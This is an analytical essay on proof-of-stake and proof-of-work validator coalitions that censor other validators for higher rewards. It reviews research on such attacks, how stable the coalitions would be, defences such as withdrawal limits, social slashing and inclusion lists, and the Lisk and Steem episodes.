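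An organizer could reassure potential members with a contract like the one in an earlier attack, described in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023). In that attack, the organizer posts the contract on a different blockchain and offers a bribe, financed by double spending. Everyone who joins pays a deposit. The contract orders an attack only after members with more than t of the power have joined, and returns the deposits if too few join. It destroys the deposit of any member who disobeys, and the deposit is larger than anything a member could gain by disobeying. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest validators then never do better than those who join, and sometimes do worse.

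The 2025 attack uses neither the bribe nor the deposits, so it costs almost nothing to launch, but members' only reason to keep the agreement is the higher income.

### If the pot is not fixed

If the protocol doesn't issue the excluded validators' rewards, the initiator has no financial motive to post the invitation, because it only breaks even under f(V) = V and loses money under Ethereum's V² rule. Validators still have an incentive to respond, however. If the coalition will take six of ten validators, one that expects everyone else to respond can earn 0.056 on average under the first rule and 0.033 under the second, compared with nothing if it refuses. Someone who wanted to harm the chain for other reasons could therefore still post the invitation and count on this incentive. The incentive is weaker under V², because a validator whose own response decides the outcome does better by refusing.

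Yeo and Zhang also count only block rewards as income. But a proof-of-stake validator owns coins, or manages them for customers, and the value of those coins can matter far more than a year's rewards. Suppose a chain with a fixed pot of rewards pays 5% a year, and a coalition excludes a fifth of the voting power. A member with 100 coins at stake then earns 6.25 coins a year instead of 5. A lasting price fall of about 1.2% would cancel the first year's gain. A miner who rents machines and sells new coins immediately would lose from the exclusion only if the price fell by more than 20%.

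The game ends after one exclusion, so a place in the coalition may look safer than it is, because someone could post another invitation the next day. The game also gives the victims no chance to respond by warning users, starting their own chain or offering members money to defect.

### When people would notice

The attack is profitable only if the coalition knows how many validators it can exclude before the price falls. Yeo and Zhang suggest two ways to estimate this number. Slow networks make validators look absent, so the coalition could exclude about as many as normal delays might explain. It could also study how much the number of active validators has varied in the past.

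Suppose a chain has 10,000 equal validators, and the number that appear absent typically varies by about 20 from day to day. Excluding another 20 might look like chance, but it would raise the other validators' income by only 0.2%. Excluding 2,000 would raise it by 25% but be obvious. Yeo and Zhang leave open how many validators the others would have to exclude to earn the most in the long run.

These estimates describe what an outsider would see in the totals. The 20 victims would still notice that they had stopped earning, and they could tell one another. Excluding different validators each day would make the pattern harder to spot, but the game has a fixed list of members.

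The pattern of missing messages can also reveal a coalition. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a scheme for Tendermint in which validators confirm the votes they receive. Coalition members don't confirm the votes they censor, so all the victims lack confirmations from the same group. A separate set of validators, chosen for their recent performance, compares the confirmations, punishes the group and tells the others which branch to follow. The scheme depends on these validators being honest. It ignores a single validator with a network fault, and it works only when the coalition is large enough and its members all reject the same votes. Its detection threshold is therefore a minimum coalition size, whereas Yeo and Zhang's threshold limits the number of victims.

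The invitation makes secrecy even harder. It has to be public, and clear enough for strangers to understand what they are joining, so users, journalists and traders can read it as easily as validators can. The coin's price might fall as soon as responses start to add up, before the coalition has excluded anyone.

Yeo and Zhang reply that the coalition could later pass the contract off as a fundraiser or a poll, or erase it by rebuilding the chain from the block before the contract. Neither idea is convincing. Everyone who received the invitation would already know what it meant, including the responders who weren't admitted and had just lost their income. Rebuilding the chain would be highly noticeable because it would reverse other people's transactions.

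Jiang and colleagues point out that no one in the 2025 analysis ever suffers the consequences of detection, because the coalition always stops in time. That is reasonable if everyone knows η exactly. If they can only guess it, each extra exclusion brings a small gain and some risk of a crash, and the proofs don't cover that choice.

### Betting on a lower price

An attacker can profit from a falling coin price by short selling, which means borrowing coins, selling them and buying them back later for less. Yeo and Zhang take this argument from *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) to answer the common claim that large miners and validators won't attack a chain because they would destroy the value of their own coins.

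The argument applies to a system that anyone can join anonymously, that doesn't control most of the world's wealth, and that would visibly fail if some participants acted against their financial interests within it. An attacker joins this system and quietly builds a large short position on an outside market. It then does whatever the designers assumed would be too expensive for anyone. The system fails, the price drops, and the attacker earns more on the outside market than it loses inside. Even an attack that might fail can be profitable, because the attacker knows the danger is greater than other traders think.

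Ford and Böhme conclude that an open system must withstand any behavior by its participants, since it can't count on them to avoid actions that lose money. They describe their argument as an informal sketch. The argument doesn't apply where participants are known and courts or police can reach them. Ford and Böhme also suggest that costs and risk aversion may explain why such attacks are rare.

Suppose a validator has $1 million of its own coins at stake and sells another $3 million short. If the price falls by 20%, it loses $200,000 on its stake and gains $600,000 on the short sale, for a $400,000 profit before fees. The reply therefore works for a single attacker.

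Short selling works much less well for a whole coalition. Members who own their coins would have to short as many coins as they have at stake just to avoid a loss. On Ethereum, a coalition with 60% of the stake would need to short about a fifth of all ether. A staking company could avoid much of the loss without short selling, because most of the coins belong to its customers, but it might lose those customers.

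Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, estimate how much an attacker could earn by shorting Bitcoin. Buying enough machines and energy for a majority attack would have cost $24.1 billion in January 2026, but the attacker could have cashed out only about $1.02 billion. Large short sales push the price down before the attack begins, and other traders stop buying when they suspect the seller knows something. In their simulations, the sales were typically detected within about 80 minutes. Spreading them over a month didn't help, because the chance of detection over that time was above 95%. Exchanges might also be unable to pay out after a crash.

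Existing miners already own their machines, so the relevant cost to a coalition of them is the value those machines would lose, not the $24.1 billion. If the machines were worth about $24.1 billion, a fall of a little over 4% in their value would cancel the $1.02 billion. Bitcoin mining machines have few other uses, so an attack that crashed the price would probably cost miners more than that. Wang and colleagues consider only attackers who want a profit, and their figures depend on how the markets worked at the time. An attacker with a narrower target, such as the liquid staking tokens that Yang and colleagues studied, wouldn't need the whole currency to fall.

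Short selling also conflicts with the rest of the Yeo–Zhang attack. Ordinary members want the exclusion to stay hidden so that their coins keep their value, but a short seller profits only if the market finds out. A short seller could post the invitation, let others join thinking they would stay below the detection threshold, and then expose them. Potential members who understood this would have another reason not to join.

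### Rival invitations

Yeo and Zhang suggest that validators could weaken the attack by posting many invitations at once. If each validator can join only one coalition and they choose without coordinating, they may split their votes among so many coalitions that none reaches a majority.

Take ten equal validators and require six for a majority. Each initiator stays with its own invitation, and the others choose one at random.

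| Invitations | Chance that a coalition reaches six members |
|---|---|
| One | 100% |
| Two | 73% |
| Three | 14% |
| Five | 0.2% |

Two invitations give a large chain little protection. With 1,000 validators, one of the two coalitions will almost always have slightly more than half of them. Three invitations would leave each coalition with about a third.

Every validator has a selfish reason to post these invitations early, because an initiator is certain of a place in its own coalition. The resulting rush could make the attack fail.

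This defense is weak because validators have no reason to choose at random. Yeo and Zhang prove that if all the others join one coalition, a validator's best response is to join it too. The blockchain records messages in order, so validators can all follow the obvious rule "join the first invitation" without discussing it. Joining is also free, and unless something prevents it, a validator can respond to every invitation. The first coalition then wins, just as it would without rivals. Yeo and Zhang accept that rival invitations stop working once everyone believes that everyone else will join the first one.

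### Why nobody has seen the attack

Yeo and Zhang say such attacks are typically not observed in practice and give four possible reasons, starting with the one they find most likely.

Yeo and Zhang prefer the explanation that attacks happen but are too small to notice. A private group could perhaps exclude a few validators and let people blame the network. The explanation is much less plausible for the attack they describe, which begins with a public message to everyone.

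They also suggest that validators aren't fully rational. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, yet in experiments many don't. If even a few validators might declare false powers, the others can't be sure that the coalition will have a majority, and may not join. This uncertainty protects proof-of-stake chains less because deposits are public.

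A third reason is that the contract is lasting evidence against the person who posted it. Accounts on open blockchains don't carry names, but researchers have often linked them to people using network traffic. Being identified would matter most to companies with customers and a legal address, and to attackers on private chains, whose operators could expel them.

Finally, validators have financial interests outside the chain. Yeo and Zhang note that these can work in either direction, since a short seller wants the price to fall while most other investors want it to rise.

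Their game suggests a simpler explanation. A validator has a strong reason to respond only if it expects many others to respond, and so far validators have had no reason to expect that. They can all ignore an invitation without any agreement or enforcement, and everyone except a would-be initiator does better that way than under the attack. This could change quickly if a credible invitation began to attract large validators, because each new response would make refusing more dangerous for the rest.

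## Whether large validators would join and whether a coalition would last

An invitation to censor would become credible if a few of the biggest validators accepted it. Jiang and colleagues argue that these validators can expect to lose from the attack, because an open invitation might leave them out of the coalition. Even if they joined, a majority of the members could later exclude the rest in the same way.

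### The draw for places

The model has a few large validators ("whales"), each with voting power α, and many small ones ("minnows"). As in the original game, everyone responds, and the contract admits responders in random order until the coalition has at least a share t of the voting power and at least k members. The detection threshold sets the minimum size k.

Suppose the coalition ends up with N large validators and a total voting power of S. With a fixed pot, those N validators earn αN/S between them, and the large validators outside earn nothing. Jiang and colleagues define the whales' gain as the average of this amount over all possible orders:

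Φ = E[αN / S].

They compare it with αw, which is what all w large validators together earn when nobody attacks.

The gain can fall below the honest income, as in an example where one validator has 40% of the power and six others have 10% each. The coalition needs more than half of the power and a minimum number of members.

| Minimum number of members | Large validator's expected income | Each small validator's expected income |
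|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.381 | 0.103 |
| 7 (nobody excluded) | 0.400 | 0.100 |

In each of the first four rows, the large validator misses out only if it comes last in the random order, which happens with probability 1/7. The rows differ in how much it earns when it gets in. In a coalition of three it earns 0.667, which easily makes up for the risk. In a coalition of six it earns only 0.444, so it gains 0.044 in six cases out of seven and loses 0.4 in the seventh, which is a loss on average.

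The small validators do better in the same draw because they risk less and sometimes win more. If the large validator comes last, the six small ones divide the whole reward and earn 0.167 each, which is the highest pay per unit of power in any outcome of the draw.

The proof for many validators relies on the same effect. If the coalition always contained exactly the average number of large validators, they would earn αw between them, as before. But the number varies, and this lowers their average income. When many get in, the coalition has a lot of power and pays little per unit, and when few get in, it pays more per unit but most of them are outside.

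The loss comes from the draw, although Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the cost of detection. That cost doesn't appear in the formula for Φ because the contract never closes before the coalition is big enough to escape notice. Detection matters only because it sets this minimum size.

### Simulations for Ethereum and Solana

Jiang and colleagues simulated the draw using the stakes of actual validators, with t set to one half. The table shows how concentrated those stakes were.

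| Rank | Ethereum validator | Share of stake | Running total | Running total on Solana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lido | 22.3% | 22.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | Binance | 8.3% | 30.6% | 6.5% |
| 3 | ether.fi | 5.2% | 35.8% | 9.5% |
| 4 | Coinbase | 4.5% | 40.3% | 12.1% |
| 5 | Kraken | 3.8% | 44.1% | 14.5% |
| 6 | Figment | 3.7% | 47.8% | 16.5% |
| 7 | Blockdaemon | 2.7% | 50.5% | 18.1% |

Almost all of Ethereum's validators had the same stake of 32 ether, so Jiang and colleagues grouped them by who controlled them, which gave 10,040 groups. Solana had 1,397 validators. For each chain, the researchers decided how many validators to count as large by fitting a curve to the distribution of stakes.

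On both chains the results followed the pattern in the small example. The attack favored large validators when a small coalition was enough, hurt them when a larger one was needed, and made no difference to them when the coalition had to include everyone. On Ethereum, large validators' gain fell below the honest level once the coalition needed about 5,781 units. The theorem is conservative, since it guarantees a loss only from 7,232 units upwards.

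On Solana, the loss began at about 425 validators. The theorem doesn't apply there because it would require at least 224,137 validators. This minimum roughly doubles with each additional large validator, and Solana has more large validators than Ethereum.

The average losses are modest. The theorem's figures for Ethereum correspond to two large validators, Lido and Binance, with 30.6% of the stake between them. If the two were equal in size and the coalition needed 7,232 units, their expected share of the reward would fall from 30.6% to 29.1%, which is about the largest average loss they would face. If the coalition excluded only 1% of the units, they would lose about 0.1% of their income on average, though a company might worry more about the 1% chance of losing all of it. Attackers who want to stay hidden would choose small exclusions like this.

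The simulations also assume a fixed pot of rewards, which neither chain now has. Under the V² rule, a large Ethereum validator would usually lose money even with a guaranteed place in the coalition, which is a much stronger reason to stay out than the risk of the draw.

### Why a large validator might respond anyway

Jiang and colleagues compare joining the attack with the case where nobody attacks. But a validator that reads the invitation can only respond or refuse, and the attack may succeed either way.

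In the example with seven validators, suppose the coalition needs six members. If the large validator refuses, it earns nothing, because the six small ones form a coalition with 60% of the power. If it responds, it earns 0.381 on average. It would prefer no attack, but it does better by responding than by refusing. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) similarly argues that a mining attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed, and that other miners then have an incentive to go along with it.

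Several large validators could stop the attack by refusing together, if the others had too little power to carry it out alone. But each would be tempted to join the attack anyway. Suppose two large validators have 26% of the power each, six small ones have 8% each, and the coalition needs seven members. The small validators all respond. The table shows the expected income of one large validator.

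| Its choice | The other large validator responds | The other large validator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0.256 | 0.351 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.260 |

If both refuse, the attack fails and each earns its usual 0.26. If only one responds, it completes the coalition, and the seven members share the income of the one that refused. Each earns more by responding, whatever the other does, so both respond and each ends up with slightly less than if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which they can escape only with an agreement they can enforce or some reason outside the game to refuse, such as fear of losing customers.

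Jiang and colleagues say their result changes the equilibrium, because small validators would struggle to launch the attack without the large ones. Their figures for Ethereum don't support this. If Lido and Binance refused, the other units would still have 69.4% of the stake. The theorem begins to guarantee a loss at 7,232 small units, which is also the number needed to hold half of the stake, so at that size the attack can succeed without either large validator. The bound for Solana corresponds to about eleven large validators with 24% of the stake, and their refusal wouldn't stop the attack either.

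On Ethereum, all seven of the largest validators in the table would have to refuse to join the coalition before the rest held less than half of the stake. The top three hold more than a third, so they could at least stop the others from finalising blocks for a while.

Even these figures make coordination look easier than it is, because Lido isn't one decision-maker. It spreads many people's deposits across many separate operators, who run the validators. Lido could threaten to drop operators that joined an attack, but if each operator decides for itself, a joint refusal would involve a much larger group than seven companies. The Solana list makes coordination look harder than it is, because it counts "Figment" and "Ledger by Figment" separately, although together they hold 5%, more than the validator in first place.

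Large validators may also be able to avoid the draw by posting the invitation themselves, since the contract Yeo and Zhang describe guarantees the initiator a place. Jiang and colleagues mention that whales might use bribes or other means to get to the front of the order, but leave this for future work. The biggest companies could also skip the public invitation and agree among themselves.

On Ethereum, the seven largest validators hold 50.5% of the stake, so even Blockdaemon could defeat a private agreement among them by withdrawing. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay on collusion, describes how companies in this position may demand concessions until the talks stall. It also points out that one of the companies, or an employee, might expose the plan, and that the others would find it hard to judge that risk beforehand.

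### Can the coalition shrink?

Suppose six of ten equal validators have excluded the other four, and each of the six now earns 0.167 of a fixed total reward. Four of the six might want to exclude the other two and earn 0.25 each. Whether they can do so depends on what has happened to the four validators excluded first.

In proof of work, the excluded miners still have their machines, so if the coalition shrinks to four of the ten miners, the six outside it can build a longer chain. A similar limit applies in proof of stake as long as the excluded validators' deposits still count. The coalition can't shrink below half of the original power, so a bare majority is safe from further exclusions.

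A coalition that forms may still lose members to a rival coalition. *Coordination, Good and Bad* illustrates this with three players who each have a third of a fixed reward, any two of whom can together take all of it.

1. A and B exclude C and get half each.
2. C offers A two-thirds to switch sides and keeps one-third. B gets nothing.
3. B offers C two-thirds, and A gets nothing.

Coalitions can keep breaking up and re-forming forever, because whoever is outside can always offer one of the insiders a better deal. In game theory, a majority game has an empty core, meaning that no division of the reward is safe from every possible coalition.

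A proportional rule removes part of this instability. C can't offer A two-thirds through the protocol, because the protocol pays two equal validators half each. More generally, the majority with the least total power pays its members the most per unit of power. Any rival majority would need at least one of those members, and none of them would earn more by switching. If all ten validators are equal, every coalition of six pays each member 0.167, so nobody gains by moving between them.

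Side payments make the coalition unstable again. An excluded validator could offer to replace one of the six members and pay each of the other five 0.02. They would earn 0.187 instead of 0.167, and the newcomer would keep 0.067 instead of nothing. The member who lost its place could then make a better offer. Validators can easily send each other coins, and a contract could make the payments automatic, so the payment rule doesn't prevent outsiders from bidding for a place in the coalition.

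### If the victims are gone for good

The limit on how far a coalition can shrink disappears once the validators it excluded have no voting power. Many Cosmos chains can remove validators for downtime, and on Ethereum validators can lose their voting power more slowly through withdrawals or penalties. A majority of the remaining validators can then control the chain, so they again have an incentive to exclude the rest.

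Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied a closely related problem in politics in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), a later version of which was published in 2008 as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies". In their model, a group with a majority of the power can permanently eliminate everyone else, and the survivors share a fixed reward in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to eliminate others later.

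A coalition is self-enforcing if no majority within it could eliminate the rest and then be safe from the same treatment. We can work out which coalitions qualify by starting with the smallest, assuming that members have nearly equal power but no two groups are exactly tied.

| Members | Is the coalition self-enforcing? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes |
| 2 | No, because the stronger member eliminates the weaker one |
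| 3 | Yes, because any two who eliminated the third would be left as an unstable pair |
| 4 to 6 | No, because three members can eliminate the others and then be safe |
| 7 | Yes, because any majority would have four to six members and be unstable |
| 8 to 14 | No, because seven members can eliminate the others and then be safe |

Of ten initial validators, seven therefore remain. Members of a coalition of six would each earn more at first, 0.167 instead of 0.143, but three of them would then eliminate the other three. Validators who anticipate this prefer the coalition of seven. Four of the seven won't eliminate the other three, because one of the four would be eliminated next and so refuses to take part.

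The seven survivors are the weakest of the ten. Each member's share depends on the coalition's total power, so members want partners with as little power as possible. If the rule requires two-thirds of the power instead of a majority, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and a group of ten validators again shrinks to seven.

Size can be an even greater disadvantage when one validator is much larger than the others. Suppose four validators have 45%, 23%, 18% and 14% of the power. The largest needs only one ally to reach a majority, but once the two had eliminated the others, it would hold more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate its ally too. The same is true if it has two allies. The three smaller validators together hold 55%, so they can eliminate the largest. They can trust each other afterwards because if two of them eliminated the third, the larger of the two could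 then eliminate the smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find conditions under which the most powerful individuals are not part of the ruling coalition.

Ethereum's seven largest validators would not form a self-enforcing coalition if everyone else were gone and Lido acted as one company. Six of them could eliminate ether.fi, the third largest, and then no majority of the six could safely eliminate anyone else. Lido would have just under half of the remaining power. Eliminating even the smallest of the other five would give it more than half, enough to eliminate the rest by itself.

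### Which assumptions hold on a blockchain

The proportional sharing in this model applies exactly when the total reward is fixed. It doesn't apply when the protocol withholds the excluded validators' rewards. Under that rule, a second exclusion, like the first, would profit the coalition's members only if the excluded validators left and the yield then rose.

Permanently eliminating competitors is more realistic in proof of stake than in proof of work. An excluded validator can return only by making a new deposit, and the coalition can refuse to put that transaction in a block. Excluded miners can return at any time until they have scrapped their machines or sold them to someone who poses no threat to the coalition.

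Stability also depends on the exact number of players, which an open system can't guarantee. If a newcomer joins a stable coalition of seven equal members, the seven weakest of the eight can eliminate the strongest, who may have been there from the start. Members also can't be sure how many separate players there are. Seven validators may belong to six companies, which may make the coalition unstable.

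Validators would also have to think several steps ahead. One that plans to stop next month would join a coalition of six, collect the higher income and leave before the others began excluding each other. Other validators may not be able to predict who will survive. If three of the six exclude the other three at random, each member's expected income stays at 0.167, since it has a half chance of earning 0.333, but half of the members end up with nothing. Repeated exclusion therefore makes joining riskier, even when it doesn't reduce the average reward.

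Members could try to bind themselves with deposits that a contract destroys if they break their promises, like those in the earlier bribery attack by Zhang and colleagues. The contract would have to run on another blockchain, because on the chain under attack, the majority that broke the promise could also keep out the transactions needed to punish it.

### Betrayal by individual members

A coalition could also fail if some members secretly helped outsiders. Kroll and colleagues expected this to defeat any agreement among miners to boycott users who pay low fees. The miners would all benefit if users had to pay more, but each could collect the low fees by mining under another name, and the others wouldn't know whom to blame.

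Excluding other miners is easier to enforce than a minimum fee. Other miners will still build on a member's block if it includes a low-fee payment, but if a member builds on an outsider's block, the majority ignores both blocks. Defecting is therefore profitable only if enough members do it to end the coalition's majority. A coalition with 51% of the power would lose its majority if a member with 2% joined the outsiders, while one with 70% could survive many such departures. But members gain less in the larger coalition. If total rewards are fixed, they earn 43% more than normal, compared with 96% more in a coalition with 51%.

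Users can make betrayal more attractive by rejecting the cartel's blocks, as ZmnSCPxj expected in the mailing-list thread that includes Bevand's reply. The chain that users accepted would have little mining power at first, and a member who moved to it could collect fees and valuable block rewards. Rejecting the blocks also removes the cartel's main protection, because the side with more mining power no longer wins automatically.

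*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) studies coalitions whose members vote in ways that reduce one another's penalties for slow blocks. It finds that if network delays are low enough, some members of a large coalition would do better by leaving and proposing their blocks early. The result concerns delay penalties rather than a share of excluded validators' rewards, and the paper leaves open how such coalitions would form.

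The research on exclusion covers even less of what could happen to a coalition. Yeo and Zhang assume that the number of validators and their voting power stay constant, and Jiang and colleagues calculate the income from a single draw. Neither paper models a second exclusion, side payments from the victims, or a member who changes sides. The political model suggests that these possibilities would affect who joins, since a place in the coalition is worth much less to a validator that expects to be excluded next.

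## Defences outside the reward formula, and what has happened in practice

Changing the reward formula can make exclusion more expensive, but it can't stop a coalition that accepts the cost or earns enough elsewhere to cover it. Punishing the members directly would deter them more, but a protocol can act only on what the chain records, which a majority coalition controls.

### Why the protocol can't punish the coalition

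Ethereum slashes a validator only after a proposer has put proof of the offence into a block. If a coalition member signs two contradictory votes, outsiders can publish the proof, but the coalition can keep it out of the chain while still recording proof against outsiders. Members who merely ignore other validators commit no slashable offence.

The coalition also controls who joins and leaves, because a validator's request to exit and a newcomer's deposit must both be included in a block. To reduce competition, it can include the exit requests and refuse the deposits. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this in which the leaders of existing stake pools block the registration of new ones.

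The remaining defenses therefore try to buy time, help the victims organize, or let users overrule the coalition.

### Slowing withdrawals

Ethereum already limits withdrawals to 256 ether per epoch, or about 1.75 million a month. Suppose 40 million ether is staked, and a coalition with 70% of it excludes the validators who staked the other 12 million. Suppose also that all the excluded validators ask to leave at once, and that the coalition records their requests.

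- At first, the coalition's income from issuance is about a quarter below normal.
- After 139 days, 8 million ether has left. Fewer votes are missing and the yield has risen, so the coalition's income is back to normal.
- After 208 days, all the victims have gone, and the coalition earns about 20% more than before the attack.

The coalition gives up about 5% of a year's issuance before its income recovers, or somewhat more including its losses around empty slots. The limit gives users months to respond, but the attack is still profitable if they do nothing.

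Buterin also suggests freezing all withdrawals for as long as the protocol detects an attack. The victims' stake would then stay registered, so the collective penalty would continue. But the victims could not withdraw their deposits while the penalty reduced them. A long outage would trigger the same freeze, so a software failure could lock up everyone's stake.

Ethereum's developers have been considering faster withdrawals. For the Glamsterdam upgrade, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) listed one proposal to raise the exit limit and another to let departing validators use spare room in a second queue. Both would help honest stakers who need their money, but would also let a coalition empty the validator set sooner.

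### Returning as a group

Buterin's conditional deposits activate only when enough other people join. A coalition can defeat them by refusing to record the deposits, or by making its own deposits to meet the minimum, so that newcomers join expecting allies but are outnumbered.

Ethereum also limits new stake to about the same 1.75 million ether a month. Once the 12 million in the example had left, newcomers would need 16 months to match the coalition's 28 million. A special rule could admit a large group at once. But without the limit, two versions of the chain could quickly end up with entirely different validators, making it harder to punish anyone who had voted for both.

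### Forcing a choice between everyone and no one

A coalition might prefer to exclude only a few validators, which costs less and attracts less attention. Suppose six of ten equal validators want to exclude one, but every message must include the earlier messages its sender has seen. The other three validators then include the victim's vote in their own messages, so the six must either accept that vote or reject all four outsiders. Under the V² rule, excluding one validator costs each member of the coalition 10% of its income, while excluding four costs 40%.

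This rule makes small, hidden exclusions, the kind Yeo and Zhang expect, much less attractive. It does nothing against a coalition that already intends to exclude everyone else. It is also hard to enforce on coalition members, because nobody can prove that a validator has seen a particular message.

### Hiding who the validators are

Buterin's advice that validators stay anonymous doesn't help against a coalition that excludes all outsiders, because the coalition only needs to know its own members. Large staking companies also can't easily stay anonymous, since they advertise to customers.

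Anonymity also protects attackers, because users can't sue a company or take their business elsewhere if they don't know who runs a validator. In *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018) consider a system in which well-known exchanges hold all the deposits and publicly promise to behave. Customers could check the exchanges' conduct on the chain, and exchanges that broke their promise could face legal consequences. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that these exchanges could censor transactions or restrict their number to raise profits, and they doubt that such a system would differ much from one run by traditional financial companies.

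### Moving to a chain without the censors

Users can also abandon the coalition's chain. The excluded validators build their own branch, and exchanges, businesses and ordinary users install software that follows it. On this branch, the coalition's validators appear absent.

If the excluded validators hold 40% of Ethereum's stake, they will have two-thirds of the stake on their branch once the inactivity leak has cut the coalition's stake there from 60% of the original total to 20%. This takes about 27 days by the leak formula. The new software could instead delete the coalition's stake immediately, which is called social slashing. If the coalition has more than two-thirds of the stake, standard software treats its blocks as final, so users have to deliberately override that software to follow the other branch.

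The threat can deter an attack even if users are unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a chain with a fixed pot pays validators 5% a year, and a coalition with 60% of the stake excludes everyone else. Its yield rises to 8.3%, a gain of 3.3% of its stake each year. If the chance that users will destroy its whole stake is more than 1 in 30 each year, the attack loses money on average. For a coalition that excludes only 1% of the stake, a chance of about 1 in 2,000 is enough, although users are less likely to act against such a small attack.

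Gui and colleagues add that a fork could defeat an attacker who has bet on a lower price. If futures contracts follow the new chain, where fewer coins exist, the price might rise. The attacker would then lose both the stake and the bet. They note that miners face no comparable threat, because a community can't easily find and destroy their machines.

All of this depends on users agreeing that an attack has happened. Gui and colleagues discuss attackers who sabotage a chain by pretending to be offline, and warn that users could mistake a network failure for malice and punish honest validators. With exclusion, users also have to decide which side is lying. The victims can show that they published votes, but not that the coalition received them in time. A long exclusion of a third of the validators would convince users, but a few missing votes a day would not.

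### Does a fork become harder when more ether is staked?

In their case for EIP-8363, pintail and colleagues argue that heavy staking makes social slashing less credible, because exchanges, funds and staking companies would control which branch most people's coins support.

They also worry about the opposite kind of fork, which would rescue validators who should lose their stake. The precedent is from 2016, when Ethereum's users changed the ledger to return money stolen from The DAO, an investment fund on the chain. If a very large staking company faced slashing, its customers would have the motive and resources to organize a similar rescue. Once more than half of all ether is staked, stakers are a majority of the economy by value, and their opponents have no larger group to turn to.

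One participant in the forum thread on pintail and colleagues' proposal objected that nobody is likely to attack Ethereum by buying stake. The participant said the real dangers are stolen keys, compromised custodians, tampered software and government pressure, and that the proposal doesn't estimate how it would affect any of them. They also argued that many professional operators are barely breaking even, so lower rewards could reduce the number of companies an attacker would need to compromise or coerce.

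Another critic of pintail and colleagues' plan argued that at a yield of 0.13%, people at home would stop staking, while funds that want to advertise some income would continue. The remaining validators would be regulated companies that a government can easily give orders to. The critic also pointed out that staking would settle close to the 50% limit anyway if stakers came to demand almost no compensation for risk, as the proposal suggests they might.

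In reply, pintail and colleagues argue that waiting is riskier, because a later upgrade could easily raise rewards that proved too low, but companies that earn fees on most of the supply would resist a cut.

The general argument is plausible, but the 50% threshold is less clear-cut than it seems. Exchanges hold unstaked ether for their customers too, so capping staking doesn't by itself return coins to their owners. A fork also needs support from businesses whose importance doesn't depend on how much ether they hold, such as the issuers of dollar-backed tokens. Staking companies mostly risk their customers' ether, so under social slashing they would lose future fees and reputation more than their own money.

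### What inclusion lists protect

Ethereum's next planned defence against censorship is FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. In *EIP-7805*, Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues describe a protocol that picks a committee of validators in each slot. Each member publishes a list of pending transactions it can see, and whoever builds the next block has to include them. Validators vote only for blocks that satisfy the lists they have received. The test version in the Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* has 16 committee members per slot.

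One honest committee member is enough to list a transaction. Even if a coalition holds 60% of the stake, the chance that all 16 members belong to it is about 0.03%. Enforcement is much weaker because it depends on how validators vote, and a majority that ignores the lists can still get its own blocks accepted.

FOCIL's inclusion lists don't protect attestations, because attestations travel through a separate part of the network and enter blocks by different rules. FOCIL could help validators indirectly, since deposits and some withdrawal requests are transactions, which the lists can protect. A minority of proposers couldn't easily keep a newcomer out, though a majority coalition still could.

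Developers moved FOCIL from Glamsterdam to the later Hegotá upgrade to make Glamsterdam smaller. The first FOCIL test network was targeted for 31 August 2026. According to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Sets 2029 Quantum Target and Narrows Hegotá Scope*, the Foundation's protocol team ranks FOCIL as one of two changes that must ship. In *Protocol Priorities* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation expected the teams that write Ethereum's software to start on Hegotá in late 2026. In late November, the ethereum.org page *Hegotá* listed the second quarter of 2027 as the expected release, with no confirmed date.

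FOCIL could still be postponed. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026) reported that the research group Ethlabs wants Ethereum to be able to resist attacks from quantum computers by 2027, and would keep FOCIL in Hegotá only if it doesn't delay that goal. Ethlabs also questions whether FOCIL will work with the new signature methods that quantum resistance would require.

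### Lisk: sharing rewards to keep others out

The clearest proof-of-stake case of participants excluding others to gain a larger share of rewards happened on Lisk, and it did not involve ignoring blocks. Lisk used delegated proof of stake, in which coin holders elect a fixed number of block makers. It had 101 paid places for block makers. Each account could vote for up to 101 candidates, and every candidate it chose received the full weight of the account's coins.

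This rule lets a majority win every place. Suppose ten places are open and a group holds 60 of the 100 coins. It gives each of its ten candidates 60 votes, while the minority can give its own candidates at most 40 each, so the group takes all ten places. If holders had to divide their coins among candidates, the minority could put 10 votes behind each of four candidates and win four places.

On Lisk, two alliances called Elite and GDT came to hold most of the places. Each alliance's members gave part of their rewards to voters who supported its whole list. A voter who replaced one name with an outsider's could lose those payments, so outsiders found it very hard to get elected, however well they ran their machines.

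The alliances' motive was income. The fixed number of places worked like a fixed pot of money, and the alliances paid voters to keep it. Social pressure alone had not broken them up, but they lost their main advantage in 2021, when Lisk changed its voting rules so that each account could support at most ten candidates and had to divide its coins among them.

Delegated systems can also give a small amount of stake a lot of power. Brünjes and colleagues report that at one point, anyone controlling delegates who represented just 2.2% of stakeholders could have halted EOS.

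### Steem: a takeover and a fork

Steem, a blockchain for social media, had 20 main elected block makers, called witnesses. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company Steemit, which owned roughly a fifth of Steem's coins. Steemit had said it wouldn't vote with those coins. The witnesses feared Sun would, so they installed software that froze the coins.

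In early March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex used their customers' coins to vote for Sun's candidates for witness. Together with other votes, theirs were enough to replace all 20 witnesses, and the new witnesses lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after customers protested.

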